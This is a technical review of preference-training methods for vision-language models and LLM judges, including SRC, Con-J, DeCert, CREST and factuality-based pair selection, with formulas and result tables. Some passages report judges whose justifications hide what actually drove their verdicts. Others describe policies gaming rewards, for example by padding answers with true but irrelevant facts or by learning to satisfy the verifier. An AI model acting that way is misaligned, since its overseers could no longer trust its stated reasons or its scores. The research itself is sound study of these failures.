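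SRC then brings in the policy confidence, which is the probability of the whole reply under the policy:

$$p_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} P(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the image and the question, $s_t$ is the $t$-th sentence, and $T_i$ is the number of sentences in candidate $i$. The winning scores can reach tens of points while the probabilities are tiny, so the program converts both to ranks before combining them.

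The paper's formula for this conversion appears to contain a mistake. It gives rank 1 to the largest value and divides the rank by the number of candidates, $N$. The best of three candidates would get 1/3 and the worst would get 1. But the text says that a higher combined score means a better candidate, and the program marks the highest as chosen. Taken literally, the formula would train the policy towards the worst candidates. Reversing the rank makes it agree with the text:

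$$R(z_i) = \frac{N + 1 - \text{rank}(z_i)}{N}$$

The combined score is then

$$\tilde{w}_i = \alpha R(w_i) + (1 - \alpha) R(p_i)$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the judge's ranking. The candidate with the highest combined score becomes the chosen answer and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer.

Suppose the policy assigns the highest probability to candidate 3, followed by candidate 1 and then candidate 2. This is plausible because a bland sentence about a street would fit many photographs.

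| Candidate | $R(w)$ | $R(p)$ | Combined, α = 0.5 | Combined, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

Candidate 1 is the chosen answer at both values of $\alpha$. The rejected answer is candidate 2 when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and candidate 3 when it is 0.8, with the switch at 2/3. The value of $\alpha$ therefore determines whether the policy learns to avoid the false rationale or the irrelevant one.

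Converting to ranks also discards the size of the judge's preferences. Candidate 1 leads candidate 2 by 16 points and candidate 2 leads candidate 3 by 4, but both gaps become one third. DPO then treats every pair alike, unlike Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization.

### Training over several rounds

The policy trains on these pairs using the DPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$. It then generates new candidates for the same 12,000 questions, R-Scorer ranks them, and training continues. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds.

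Each round uses the policy from the end of the previous round as its reference model, so the loss discourages large changes within a round but does not tie the policy to the original seed model. Wu and colleagues also add a small amount of supervised loss to directly raise the probability of the chosen answers, which DPO alone may not do.

R-Scorer stays the same throughout. It was trained on LLaVA-1.5's candidates, but it also scores text from LLaVA-Next and from later versions of both models, none of which was in its training data.

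### Results on MMStar

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced MMStar after finding that models could answer many benchmark questions without the image. Gemini Pro, for example, scored 42.9% on the benchmark MMMU using only the text. MMStar has 1,500 questions, 250 for each of six abilities, which human reviewers selected because they require the image. When MMStar was released, GPT-4V scored 57.1% on it.

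| Model | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-Next-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the same data with short answers | 33.7 | 42.7 |
| Seed model | 34.7 | 42.6 |
| After SRC | 38.9 | 47.6 |

Learning to write rationales accounts for 2.6 points of LLaVA-1.5's improvement, while ranking and DPO account for the other 4.2. All 5.0 points of LLaVA-Next's improvement came after the seed stage. The models fine-tuned on short answers improved little, so exposure to more questions cannot explain most of the gains.

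One point on MMStar is 15 questions. If two models differ in whether they are right on a fifth of the questions, chance typically moves the gap between their scores by about 1.2 points. Gains of 4.2 and 5.0 points are much larger than that. The gain for LLaVA-Next may be slightly overstated, because its reported score comes from the second of three rounds, and some of the gain is luck if Wu and colleagues picked that round for its MMStar score.

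The improvement was broad, but LLaVA-Next's score for reasoning about particular objects fell from 54.8 to 52.4. Its score rose from 29.6 to 39.6 in mathematics and from 63.6 to 69.2 in coarse perception, which concerns the image as a whole. It also improved on two other benchmarks, from 32.1 to 37.5 on HallusionBench, which tests for hallucination, and from 68.7 to 71.4 on ChartQA. The training data includes 7,761 questions from ChartQA, so the gain there is weak evidence of improvement on unfamiliar tasks.

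Six earlier preference-training methods brought LLaVA-1.5 to between 32.2 and 33.7 on MMStar. Most of them are designed to make image descriptions accurate, and SRC also relied more on outside sources: the correct answer to every question, rationales from a model ten times the policy's size, and a judge trained on GPT-4o's scores. The "self" in its name refers to the candidates and the factual checks, which come from the policy itself.

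*Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains* (2025) tries to avoid using labels. Its method scores a reply by combining five measures of the model's own output, including semantic similarity and lexical overlap, each weighted by its estimated reliability. This makes training data cheaper, but without the correct answer, it is harder to detect a reply that is coherent but wrong.

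MMStar checks answers, so it cannot show directly whether SRC improved the rationales. For that, Wu and colleagues offer selected examples and a measure called semantic entropy, which is low when repeated replies to the same question have the same meaning. The entropy rose slightly at first and then fell over later rounds, which they interpret as greater consistency. But a model can give the same bad rationale every time. SRC also favours replies to which the policy already assigns high probability, which could lower the entropy without improving the rationales.

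A more direct test would be to have people grade rationales from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The paper's human comparison covers only the judge. Another test would be to alter a rationale and see whether the answer changes with it. If the model still answers "two" after someone replaces the woman and the boy in the rationale with three cyclists, the answer did not depend on the rationale.

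### Which parts of the method matter

Wu and colleagues tested variants of the method with a single round of training on LLaVA-1.5. The second column of scores covers fine-grained perception, which concerns small details of an image.

| Judge and scoring method | MMStar | Fine-grained perception |
|---|---|---|
| None (seed model) | 34.7 | 26.0 |
| R-Scorer, sum (default) | 36.5 | 33.6 |
| R-Scorer, sum, no factual checks | 35.2 | 26.4 |
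| R-Scorer, count | 35.4 | 20.8 |
| 7B version of R-Scorer, sum | 36.8 | 32.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, sum | 36.3 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, sum | 36.1 | 31.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, each answer scored separately | 35.3 | 27.2 |

Removing the factual checks lowered the overall score by 1.3 points, which could be chance. Almost all of the loss was in fine-grained perception, where the model answered 18 fewer of the 250 questions correctly. The checks should help this ability most, so the result is more convincing than the overall difference alone. It also indicates that R-Scorer can use factual checks even though it never saw any in training.

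The comparison between the sum and the count is a reason to be cautious about scores in single categories. The count did far worse in fine-grained perception, falling below even the seed model, but in reasoning about particular objects it scored 48.0 against 40.8 for the sum. Ties like the one between candidates 2 and 3 could explain why the count is weaker overall, but not why it is much better at one ability and much worse at another. If category scores can swing this much between similar runs, part of the apparent benefit of factual checks may also be chance.

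R-Scorer beat Qwen-2.5-72B by three questions (0.2 points) and LLaMA-3.1-70B by six. Wu and colleagues describe it as superior to both, but these leads are too small to interpret. It is safer to conclude that a judge with about 2% of the parameters worked as well as the large ones, which is still useful when each round needs up to 360,000 scores. The 7B version's advantage over the 1.5B version is also too small to interpret, and it requires four to five times as much computing.

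With Qwen-2.5-72B as the judge for both methods, pairwise scoring gave 36.3 and separate scoring gave 35.3. In fine-grained perception, the gain from pairwise scoring with the same judge was 4.8 points. Wu and colleagues cite a gain of 6.4 points, but that figure compares Qwen's separate scores with R-Scorer's pairwise scores.

The two prompts also set different criteria. The criterion for separate scoring is how closely a rationale resembles the reference, while the pairwise criteria are whether it fits the image and supports the answer. Some or all of the difference could come from the criteria, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of comparing answers.

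The first stage of fine-tuning seems to matter a lot. Without it, SRC raised LLaVA-1.5 to only 34.0 and LLaVA-Next to 44.2. The six category scores in the appendix for LLaVA-1.5 average 35.7, so at least one of the figures must be wrong, but 34.0 and 35.7 are both well below 38.9. A policy that replies in a word or two probably gives the judge few rationales to compare.

Prompting for a rationale was less effective than SRC. LLaVA-1.5 did not produce one when prompted. LLaVA-Next did, and its mathematics score rose from 29.6 to 35.6, but its overall score fell from 42.6 to 40.8. Fine-tuning on short answers raised the mathematics score almost as much, to 35.2. Simpler methods therefore achieved more than half of SRC's ten-point gain in mathematics.

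### Does policy confidence help?

Wu and colleagues include policy confidence in the ranking because the judge may assign neutral scores to candidates of similar quality, and because its biases may distort the order. Yet they report that performance improved as they increased $\alpha$, the weight on R-Scorer, with the largest gain in mathematics, from 26.4 to 32.4. This trend suggests that $\alpha = 1$, which removes policy confidence from the ranking, might work best, and it provides no evidence that policy confidence improved the pairs.

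SRC's measure of policy confidence also penalises long rationales. It multiplies the probabilities of the sentences, so each additional sentence lowers the result. If each sentence has a probability of 0.1, a two-sentence rationale gets 0.01 and a four-sentence rationale gets 0.0001, so the longer one ranks lower even though its sentences are just as probable. Using the average log-probability per token would remove most of this effect.

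The length penalty might accidentally do some good by partly offsetting any preference for longer answers that R-Scorer may have picked up from GPT-4o. When Chen and colleagues lengthened answers without changing their meaning, GPT-4V scored them an average of 0.6 points higher on a five-point scale, and Gemini scored them 0.75 points higher. But the penalty applies equally to padding and to a necessary step in a proof, which may be one reason mathematics results improved when policy confidence counted for less.

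Xiao, Xu and Gan point out in *VL-Calibration* that vision-language models often give wrong answers with high confidence, so high confidence is also a poor sign of accuracy in these models. They add that a single confidence score cannot show whether a model misread the image or read it correctly but reasoned badly. *Linking Perception Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model when its confidence matches what it perceives. Policy confidence might be more useful for ranking after such training.

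In another appendix, Wu and colleagues report that chosen candidates generally have higher policy confidence than rejected ones, and they treat this as evidence of a positive relationship. But policy confidence helped determine which candidates were chosen, so some difference would appear even if confidence had nothing to do with quality. Comparing policy confidence with R-Scorer's ranking alone would avoid this problem.

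A developer could also use policy confidence only to break ties in the judge's ranking. This would handle neutral scores without changing the rest of the judge's ranking. In the bus shelter example, candidate 3 would then be the rejected answer under the sum, whatever the policy's confidence. Under the count, candidates 2 and 3 tie, so candidate 2 would be rejected based on policy confidence.

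## Con-J and decision certificates: judges trained to justify their verdicts

R-Scorer writes a one-sentence justification before each score, but Wu and colleagues tested only the scores. Many other generative judges give their reasons first. Writing reasons might improve the verdict, because the judge has to examine both answers before it chooses. A developer might also learn from the reasons why the judge chose as it did. Experiments since 2024 show that training on reasons can improve verdicts, but they provide much weaker evidence that the reasons describe how the judge decided.

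### Con-J: a judge trained on its own judgements

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, trained a judge called Con-J from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a general language model, using pairs of answers that people had already labelled. The model writes eight judgements of each pair, each with a justification followed by a verdict. A program compares the verdicts with the human label and matches correct judgements with ones that were wrong or gave no verdict, which yields up to four preference pairs. DPO then makes the correct judgement in each preference pair more probable relative to the other, but no step in the procedure checks the justifications.

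Sometimes all eight verdicts agree, which leaves no opposing verdicts to pair. Ye and colleagues therefore add hinted samples. They tell the model which answer is better and ask it to explain why, then do the same with the wrong answer named as better. This adds one more pair for every prompt, in which the model wrote each justification to fit a verdict it was given.

They tested the judge on three private datasets with human labels. The figures are percentages of verdicts that matched the label.

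| Judge | Text creation | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Reward model, one answer at a time | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
| Reward model, both answers together | 69.2 | 84.6 | 69.6 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Con-J without hinted samples | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J, supervised fine-tuning only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J before training | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |

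Con-J's lead over the reward models is statistically significant only in text creation. Reading both answers together, which is PairRanker's main idea, did not help the reward model on this data.

Supervised fine-tuning on the right judgements alone brought almost no improvement. Ye and colleagues suggest that right judgements of different prompts can look nearly identical. For example, "answer 1 has logical errors" may be correct for one prompt and "answer 2 has logical errors" for another. A model that imitates these judgements can learn the phrasing without learning to tell which answer has the errors. DPO trains the model on both a right and a wrong judgement of the same prompt.

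The hinted samples added 11.1 points in text creation and 7.6 in mathematics. When all eight verdicts are wrong, the hint is the only way to get a correct one, so these samples probably help most on prompts that are hard for the model. Much of Con-J's accuracy therefore depends on justifications written to fit a label that was already given.

### What the reasons add, and where they part from the verdict

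Ye and colleagues also trained a version of Con-J that gives only a verdict. On an ordinary mathematics test it was about as accurate as the version that writes reasons.

The difference appeared when Ye and colleagues biased the training data. They used mathematics problems where the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong. In some training pairs, GPT-4o lengthened the correct answer by restating its main points at the end, so that length predicted the label. In the test pairs, the wrong answers were lengthened instead. Once more than a third of the training data carried the bias, the verdict-only judge did significantly worse than the full one. With a bias towards informal wording, the gap appeared when a fifth of the data was biased. They argue that a justification gives the judge something to learn that depends less on the biased label, but leave open whether this also explains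 Con-J's lead on real data.

GPT-4o then graded the justifications from five versions of Con-J, trained on between 2,000 and 50,000 pairs. The justifications became more correct as the verdicts became more accurate, but they agreed less often with the verdict that followed them. In one example, soldiers must lay a 2,000-metre line and have averaged 350 metres a day for three days. They need to average 475 metres a day over the remaining two days, but one answer says 700. Con-J chose the answer with 475, yet its justification described the wrong answer as "straightforward and accurate" and did not mention the error.

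Ye and colleagues suspect that the verdict improved faster than the reasons because the labels cover only the verdict. They used GPT-4o as the only grader and dropped every question where its verdict conflicted with the label, so the trend may not hold for harder questions.

### What a decision certificate contains

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) train a judge on the quality of its reasons as well as its verdict. Their method, Decision Certificate Supervision (DeCert), has the judge write its justification in a fixed format called a decision certificate. For each criterion, such as correctness or clarity, the judge makes a checkable observation about each answer, names a winner or a tie, and explains why. It then combines the results into a final choice.

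One example question asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A gives 6.62 hours, which is right. Answer B gives about five minutes because it divides by 3,600 instead of multiplying. Two certificates both choose A, but one identifies the conversion error, while the other calls the five-minute result factually correct and prefers A for its presentation. Con-J's program would treat the two certificates as equally good.

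DeCert gives each certificate three scores between 0 and 1.

Soundness measures whether the claims are true and the conclusions follow from them. A language model checks each observation against the answers, and no conclusion can score higher than the weakest claim it depends on. The certificate that identifies the conversion error scores 0.944, compared with 0.232 for the other.

To measure coverage, GPT-4o-mini reads the question and both answers, but not the certificate, and lists up to six issues that should decide the comparison. Coverage is the share of these issues, weighted by importance, that the certificate addresses with valid claims. Here the two certificates score 1.0 and 0.5.

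Decision support measures whether the stated results are enough to justify the verdict. Each criterion has a weight. For science questions these are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. If every criterion is either settled for one side or left open, the score is

$$S_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1 + W_{\text{for}} - W_{\text{against}} - W_{\text{open}}}{2}$$

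where the $W$ terms are the total weights of the criteria that favour the chosen answer, favour the other answer, or remain open. Suppose a certificate establishes that the chosen answer wins on correctness and instructions but leaves the other two criteria open. Its score is (1 + 0.65 − 0.35)/2 = 0.65. Open criteria count against the verdict, so a judge cannot get full marks by discussing only what favours its choice. Both certificates about light score 1.0, because each one's stated results point to A.

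The quality score $Q$ is the geometric mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes $Q$ zero. The two certificates get 0.981 and 0.488. The total score then adds the verdict:

$$\text{total} = \frac{O + \lambda Q}{1 + \lambda}$$

$O$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Sun and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so a right verdict with the worst possible justification scores 0.67 and a wrong verdict with the best possible justification scores 0.33. Any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 keeps every right verdict above every wrong one. The program uses only the order of the scores within each prompt, so any other value in that range would select the same training pairs.

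### Training on certificates

For each prompt, the program collects three judgements from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. If some verdicts are right and others wrong, it pairs the judgement with the highest total score and the one with the lowest. If all are right, it pairs the best and worst justifications, provided their $Q$ scores differ by more than 0.25. It discards prompts where every verdict is wrong, whereas Con-J can still train on these because it adds a hinted pair for every prompt.

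Sun and colleagues obtained about 8,000 preference pairs from about 12,000 human-labelled comparisons, including 3,000 pairs in which both verdicts are right. They trained two 8-billion-parameter judges and compared them with judges trained only on the verdicts in the same data.

| Test | Llama-3.1, verdicts only | Llama-3.1, DeCert | Qwen3, verdicts only | Qwen3, DeCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 63.3 | 67.0 | 73.5 | 76.2 |
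| JudgeBench, right in both orders | 39.1 | 42.6 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model with no special training as a judge, scores 72.5 on RM-Bench and 59.8 on JudgeBench. DeCert's gains are consistent, but both judges still score well below GPT-4o on JudgeBench.

Pairs of judgements in which both verdicts are right seem to help. Adding them to verdict-only training raised the Llama judge's score on RM-Bench from 46.7% to 52.9%, counting only comparisons it got right in both orders. Some of the gain could come just from having more pairs. Training on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected judgements assigned at random would help separate the two effects.

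The result also depends on how the three scores are combined. With an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean, the same measure fell to 43.0%, lower than when justifications were not scored at all.

To test the scores, Sun and colleagues damaged 2,000 certificates in known ways and recorded how often each score fell by more than 0.05.

| Damage | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined (Q) |
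|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Key issues removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

Each score mainly detects the fault it was designed for. $Q$ also fell in 16.5% of cases where the edit only added a true advantage of the losing answer, so training on $Q$ may slightly discourage judges from admitting the loser's strengths.

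Omissions are the hardest fault to detect, perhaps partly because the lists of issues are inaccurate. On 500 human-annotated comparisons, GPT-4o-mini's lists had a recall of 0.29 and a precision of 0.32. Coverage therefore measures agreement with a list that misses most of what people considered important.

In another test, Sun and colleagues edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed. The untrained Llama judge updated its justification in 64.5% of cases and the trained one in 88.9%. With training, the share of justifications that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. Training thus made the justifications follow the answers more closely, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't establish whether the verdict came from the justification.

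### CREST: testing what a rationale can support

DeCert grades a judge's reasons. *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024) introduced CREST, which grades the policy's own rationales without using a judge to compare them. CREST tests whether a rationale leads to correct answers on related questions, whereas R-Scorer grades a rationale partly by how closely it resembles a reference.

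CREST works on multiple-choice questions. Suppose the question is which mammal lays eggs, and the options are bat, platypus, dolphin and otter. One rationale is that the platypus is a monotreme, and only monotremes among mammals lay eggs. Another is that the platypus has a bill like a duck's. Both lead to the right answer. CREST then gives the model each rationale again and asks separately whether each option is correct. Only the first rationale helps to rule out the otter, since the second contains no information about it.

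The policy writes 16 rationales for each question. CREST fine-tunes it on those that reach the right answer and do not fail too many follow-up questions, then applies DPO to a mixture of two kinds of preference pair:

- Answer pairs prefer a rationale that led to the right answer over one that led to a wrong answer.
- Follow-up pairs prefer a rationale that led to more correct follow-up answers over one that led to fewer.

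Lee and colleagues tested the method on ReClor (logic questions from graduate admission exams), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CSQA (common sense). The table gives accuracy for Llama 3 8B.

| Training | ReClor | ARC-Challenge | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rationales with the right answer | 64.4 | 80.7 | 78.5 |
| Only those that also pass the follow-up filter | 66.1 | 81.4 | 79.4 |
| Filter and preference pairs (full CREST) | 69.5 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
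| Correct answers only, no rationales | 77.4 | 80.8 | 80.2 |

CREST beat the other methods that train a model on its own rationales, but training on the answers alone scored 7.9 points higher than CREST on ReClor.

As the share of follow-up pairs rose, accuracy improved on ReClor's hard questions but tended to fall on its easy questions, which contain exploitable biases. The best mixture had 60% follow-up pairs. GPT-4o also graded rationales for 100 questions. Training on answer pairs alone raised their logical correctness from 3.28 to 3.41 but lowered their robustness from 2.92 to 2.81. The full mixture raised both scores, to 3.51 and 2.95. These differences are small, but the decline in robustness resembles what happened to Con-J. In both cases, rewarding only the outcome improved the outcome but made part of the reasoning worse.

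Follow-up questions need a set of answer options with a known correct answer, so CREST cannot yet grade an essay or a piece of advice. The questions can also be too easy to pass, because a rationale that merely asserted "the answer is platypus and the others are wrong" would support every follow-up answer without giving a reason.

### Do justifications reflect what drove the verdict?

A justification is faithful if it reflects the features of the answers that determined the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) calls a justification rationalised if it is persuasive but cites features that did not determine the verdict. Nobody can list everything that influenced a language model's verdict, so researchers change something irrelevant and see whether the verdict and the justification change with it.

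In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six judges by attaching invented labels to pairs of answers, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapping the labels. On creative writing, Claude-3-Haiku chose the first text 71 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, but its justifications never mentioned the dates. GPT-4o shifted by 30 points on factual questions and 16 on creative writing, and its justifications never mentioned the dates either.

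Two judges were exceptions on factual questions. Gemma-3-27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its justifications and Qwen3-235B in 57%, though both still shifted by more than 30 points. On creative writing, they mentioned the dates in 0% and 5%, respectively. For labels that named a human, a language model or an unknown source as the author, the mention rate rarely exceeded 2% for any judge. All six models are now old. Each condition had only 100 pairs, but the larger shifts are far beyond what chance would produce.

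An omission does not prove that the stated reasons are false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. A judge might favour an answer for its clarity and its date, and report only the clarity. But a developer who reads justifications to look for bias would still miss the effect of the date.

Tapwal and colleagues propose that the judge first write notes on each criterion, with quoted passages. The program then locks the notes, and the judge scores the answers from them alone. They report that this made verdicts and explanations markedly more stable in tests on 1,000 summaries with true, false and meaningless labels. Locking the notes probably matters more than writing them first, since Con-J also writes its reasons before its verdict and still contradicts them. Even a judge that ignores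 labels could give false reasons for other choices.

Other researchers compare a judge's reasons with reference reasons. This tests whether the reasons are good, which is easier to measure than whether they drove the verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges with nearly equal accuracy on the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 74.1% and 74.7%. Among their correct verdicts, 40.0% of the first judge's justifications and 59.0% of the second's missed the reasons that mattered. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the references and graded the matches, so its own rate of 5.6% means little, but the gap between the other two judges is harder to dismiss.

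*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons models gave for their verdicts with reasons written by people. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. OpenAI's o3-mini matched o3 in accuracy but recovered almost 50% fewer of them. In one case, the prompt asked for advertisements with a limit of 100, which the human annotators took to mean characters. o3 checked the lengths, while o3-mini credited an answer because its heading claimed to respect the limit.

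A judge that compares two answers can be right half the time by guessing, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of sound reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that correct results with invalid reasoning were common in pairwise judging but very rare in mathematics, where a wrong method seldom produces the right number.

Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its justifications worse. Lai and colleagues found that it raised the share of right verdicts with unsound justifications from 40.0% to 46.9% in a 14-billion-parameter judge, but slightly lowered it, from 45.8% to 44.6%, in an 8-billion-parameter one. Rewarding the judges only when both verdict and reasons were right cut the shares to 29.2% and 34.6%, respectively. Wang and colleagues also found that verdict-only training reduced the match between the judge's reasons and human ones. Their combined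 reward raised the match from 25% to 37% and improved accuracy over verdict-only training by 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench.

A developer can also study what drives a judge's verdicts without relying on its justifications. *JudgeProfile* (2026) has a judge rate answers on 87 attributes, then fits weights that predict its overall verdicts from those ratings. For Qwen3.5-4B, the ratings predicted 77% of the verdicts. The weights can reveal priorities that aren't in the judge's instructions. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. However, the weights show association, not cause. Giving Qwen a written list of six criteria raised its accuracy from 63.8% to 66.8%, but moved its fitted weights further from those that best predicted the reference labels.

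## Learning to Reason for Factuality: building pairs from checked claims

A judge that gives one verdict on a whole answer may prefer it for its clarity, length or accuracy, and the stored pair doesn't show which. When accuracy matters most, a developer can measure it separately by splitting each answer into claims and checking each one. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) built preference pairs this way, using evidence from web searches. Self-Rationale Calibration also checked facts, but by having the policy answer questions about its own statements.

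### From claims to a score

"Learning to Reason for Factuality" uses an existing program called VeriScore to check claims. A language model first extracts the claims that someone could verify, such as "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889", and leaves out opinions such as "the Eiffel Tower is a moving sight". The program then searches Google for evidence on each claim. Finally, a language model judges whether the results support the claim.

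If an answer contains $T$ claims and the evidence supports $F$ of them, its factual precision is $F/T$. An answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.9. Chen and colleagues argue that a model's overall verdict would not be good enough, because even the best models hallucinate and so cannot reliably assess a long answer.

### Choosing the pair

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 3,000 questions to write out its reasoning before each answer, using the most precise of ten attempts as the training example for each question. They then collected ten answers to each of about 4,000 further questions and ran VeriScore on every answer.

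Ten answers form 45 possible pairs. The program picks the pair with the largest difference in precision, provided that it meets two conditions:

$$p_c - p_r > 0.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left|1 - \frac{l_c}{l_r}\right| \le 0.1$$

Here $p$ is precision, $l$ is length, and the subscripts mark the chosen and rejected answers. The first condition ensures that the answers differ enough in precision to be worth learning from. The second keeps the chosen answer's length within 10% of the rejected one's.

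Suppose the policy writes three answers about the history of the Eiffel Tower:

- Answer A has 300 words and 18 supported claims out of 20 (precision 0.90).
- Answer B has 320 words and 12 supported claims out of 20 (precision 0.60).
- Answer C has 90 words and 6 supported claims out of 6 (precision 1.00).

| Chosen | Rejected | Precision gap | Length difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | B | 0.40 | 72% | fails on length |
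| A | B | 0.30 | 6% | passes |
| C | A | 0.10 | 70% | fails on both |

The program stores A as chosen and B as rejected. C is the most precise answer, but it never enters the training data because there is no other answer of similar length to pair it with.

The length rule is needed because the easiest way to make an answer more precise is to leave out doubtful statements, so the more precise answer in a pair tends to be shorter. DPO can then lower its loss by shortening answers, whether or not they become more accurate. Model judges usually cause the opposite problem, because they tend to favour longer answers.

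The rule limits the pattern but does not remove it. If chosen answers were 6% shorter in most pairs, as in the example, DPO could still learn a weak preference for brevity. With both conditions applied, about 3,700 of the 4,000 questions still yielded a pair.

### Offline and online training

Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on six sets of questions that call for long, factual answers. The table shows averages over the six. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

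| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuned to reason | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Then DPO on the pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Or online training, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Or online training, precision and helpfulness | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Or online training, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |

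DPO raised precision by 11.9 points over the fine-tuned model. Its answers also contained more supported claims, so the gain did not come only from saying less. But GPT-4o preferred the DPO model's answers to the original model's in only 37.8% of comparisons. The rule for choosing pairs uses accuracy and length, and an answer can do well on both without answering the question well.

In online training, the policy writes four new answers to a question, the program scores them at once, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. This replaces the stored pairs with a reward for each answer:

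$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{answer beats the reference}]$$

The first term is precision, slightly reduced, the second rewards detail, and the third adds a bonus if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model. The reward therefore still uses a pairwise judge, but only to assess general quality and relevance. In the main version, $\lambda$ is 0 and $\mu$ is 0.1. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

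Chen and colleagues added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also lowers the reward for short answers. Answer A now gets 18/21 and answer C gets 6/7, both 0.857. An answer consisting of one correct claim gets only 0.5. This may help explain why training on precision alone did not make answers less detailed.

In the last row of the table, the reward includes detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) but not helpfulness. Both factual measures reached their highest values, while the win rate fell to its lowest. The policy had learned to add true but irrelevant statements. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

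Chen and colleagues present online training as the better method, but its reward included a helpfulness bonus that the DPO pairs lacked. Online training on precision alone raised the win rate from 37.8% to 43.5%. Adding the bonus raised it by another 10.9 points but lowered precision by 1.6 points. About two thirds of the gain in win rate therefore came from the judge's assessments of helpfulness. A fairer test would also require the chosen answer in each DPO pair to be at least as helpful as the rejected one.

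VeriScore supplied the training signal and also measured the result, although it used a different language model for each. Some of the 23-point gain in precision could come from the model learning to write claims that VeriScore accepts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. No human checked the answers.

### Is the widest gap the best?

Taking the pair with the largest precision gap seems sensible because its label is the least likely to be wrong. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, found that such pairs are not always the best for training. They had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat write biographies of famous people and scored them with FActScore, an earlier program that also checks individual claims. They then sorted the pairs into three groups by the difference in score, with the same number of pairs in each:

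- Level 1: a gap of up to 0.1
- Level 2: a gap between 0.1 and 0.2
- Level 3: a gap above 0.2

They trained a separate model on each group with DPO. The model trained on Level 2 consistently outperformed the others on questions unlike the training data.

Yuan and colleagues suggest this may be because preference training mainly brings out knowledge that the model already has, while the scores measure agreement with an outside source. Suppose the chosen biography correctly names a minor actor's birthplace, but the model got it right by chance. The gap between the pair's scores is then wide partly because of a fact that the model cannot reliably recall, and training on the pair may encourage guessing. Length is another possible reason, because they did not require the two biographies to be similarly long, and the pairs with the widest gaps may also have differed most in length.

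Chen and colleagues' threshold would exclude all of Level 1, but their rule then favours Level 3 over Level 2. Their precision still rose on all six test sets. Their questions covered many subjects, whereas Yuan and colleagues' pairs were all biographies, and this narrower training data may have made the size of the gap matter more. Comparing the three levels on a broad set of questions would help settle this.

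Yuan and colleagues' main proposal, Atomic Preference Enhanced Factuality Tuning (APEFT), builds smaller pairs by splitting the biographies into single facts. It asks the model several times whether each fact is true. If the replies are all correct or all incorrect, APEFT skips the fact. If they are mixed, it stores a correct reply as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. This focuses training on facts that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

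They added 2,063 of these pairs to the biography pairs and averaged the results over four tests, one on biographies and three on other kinds of questions.

| Model | Before training | DPO on biographies | DPO with APEFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 58.4 | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 78.2 | 72.6 | 76.2 |

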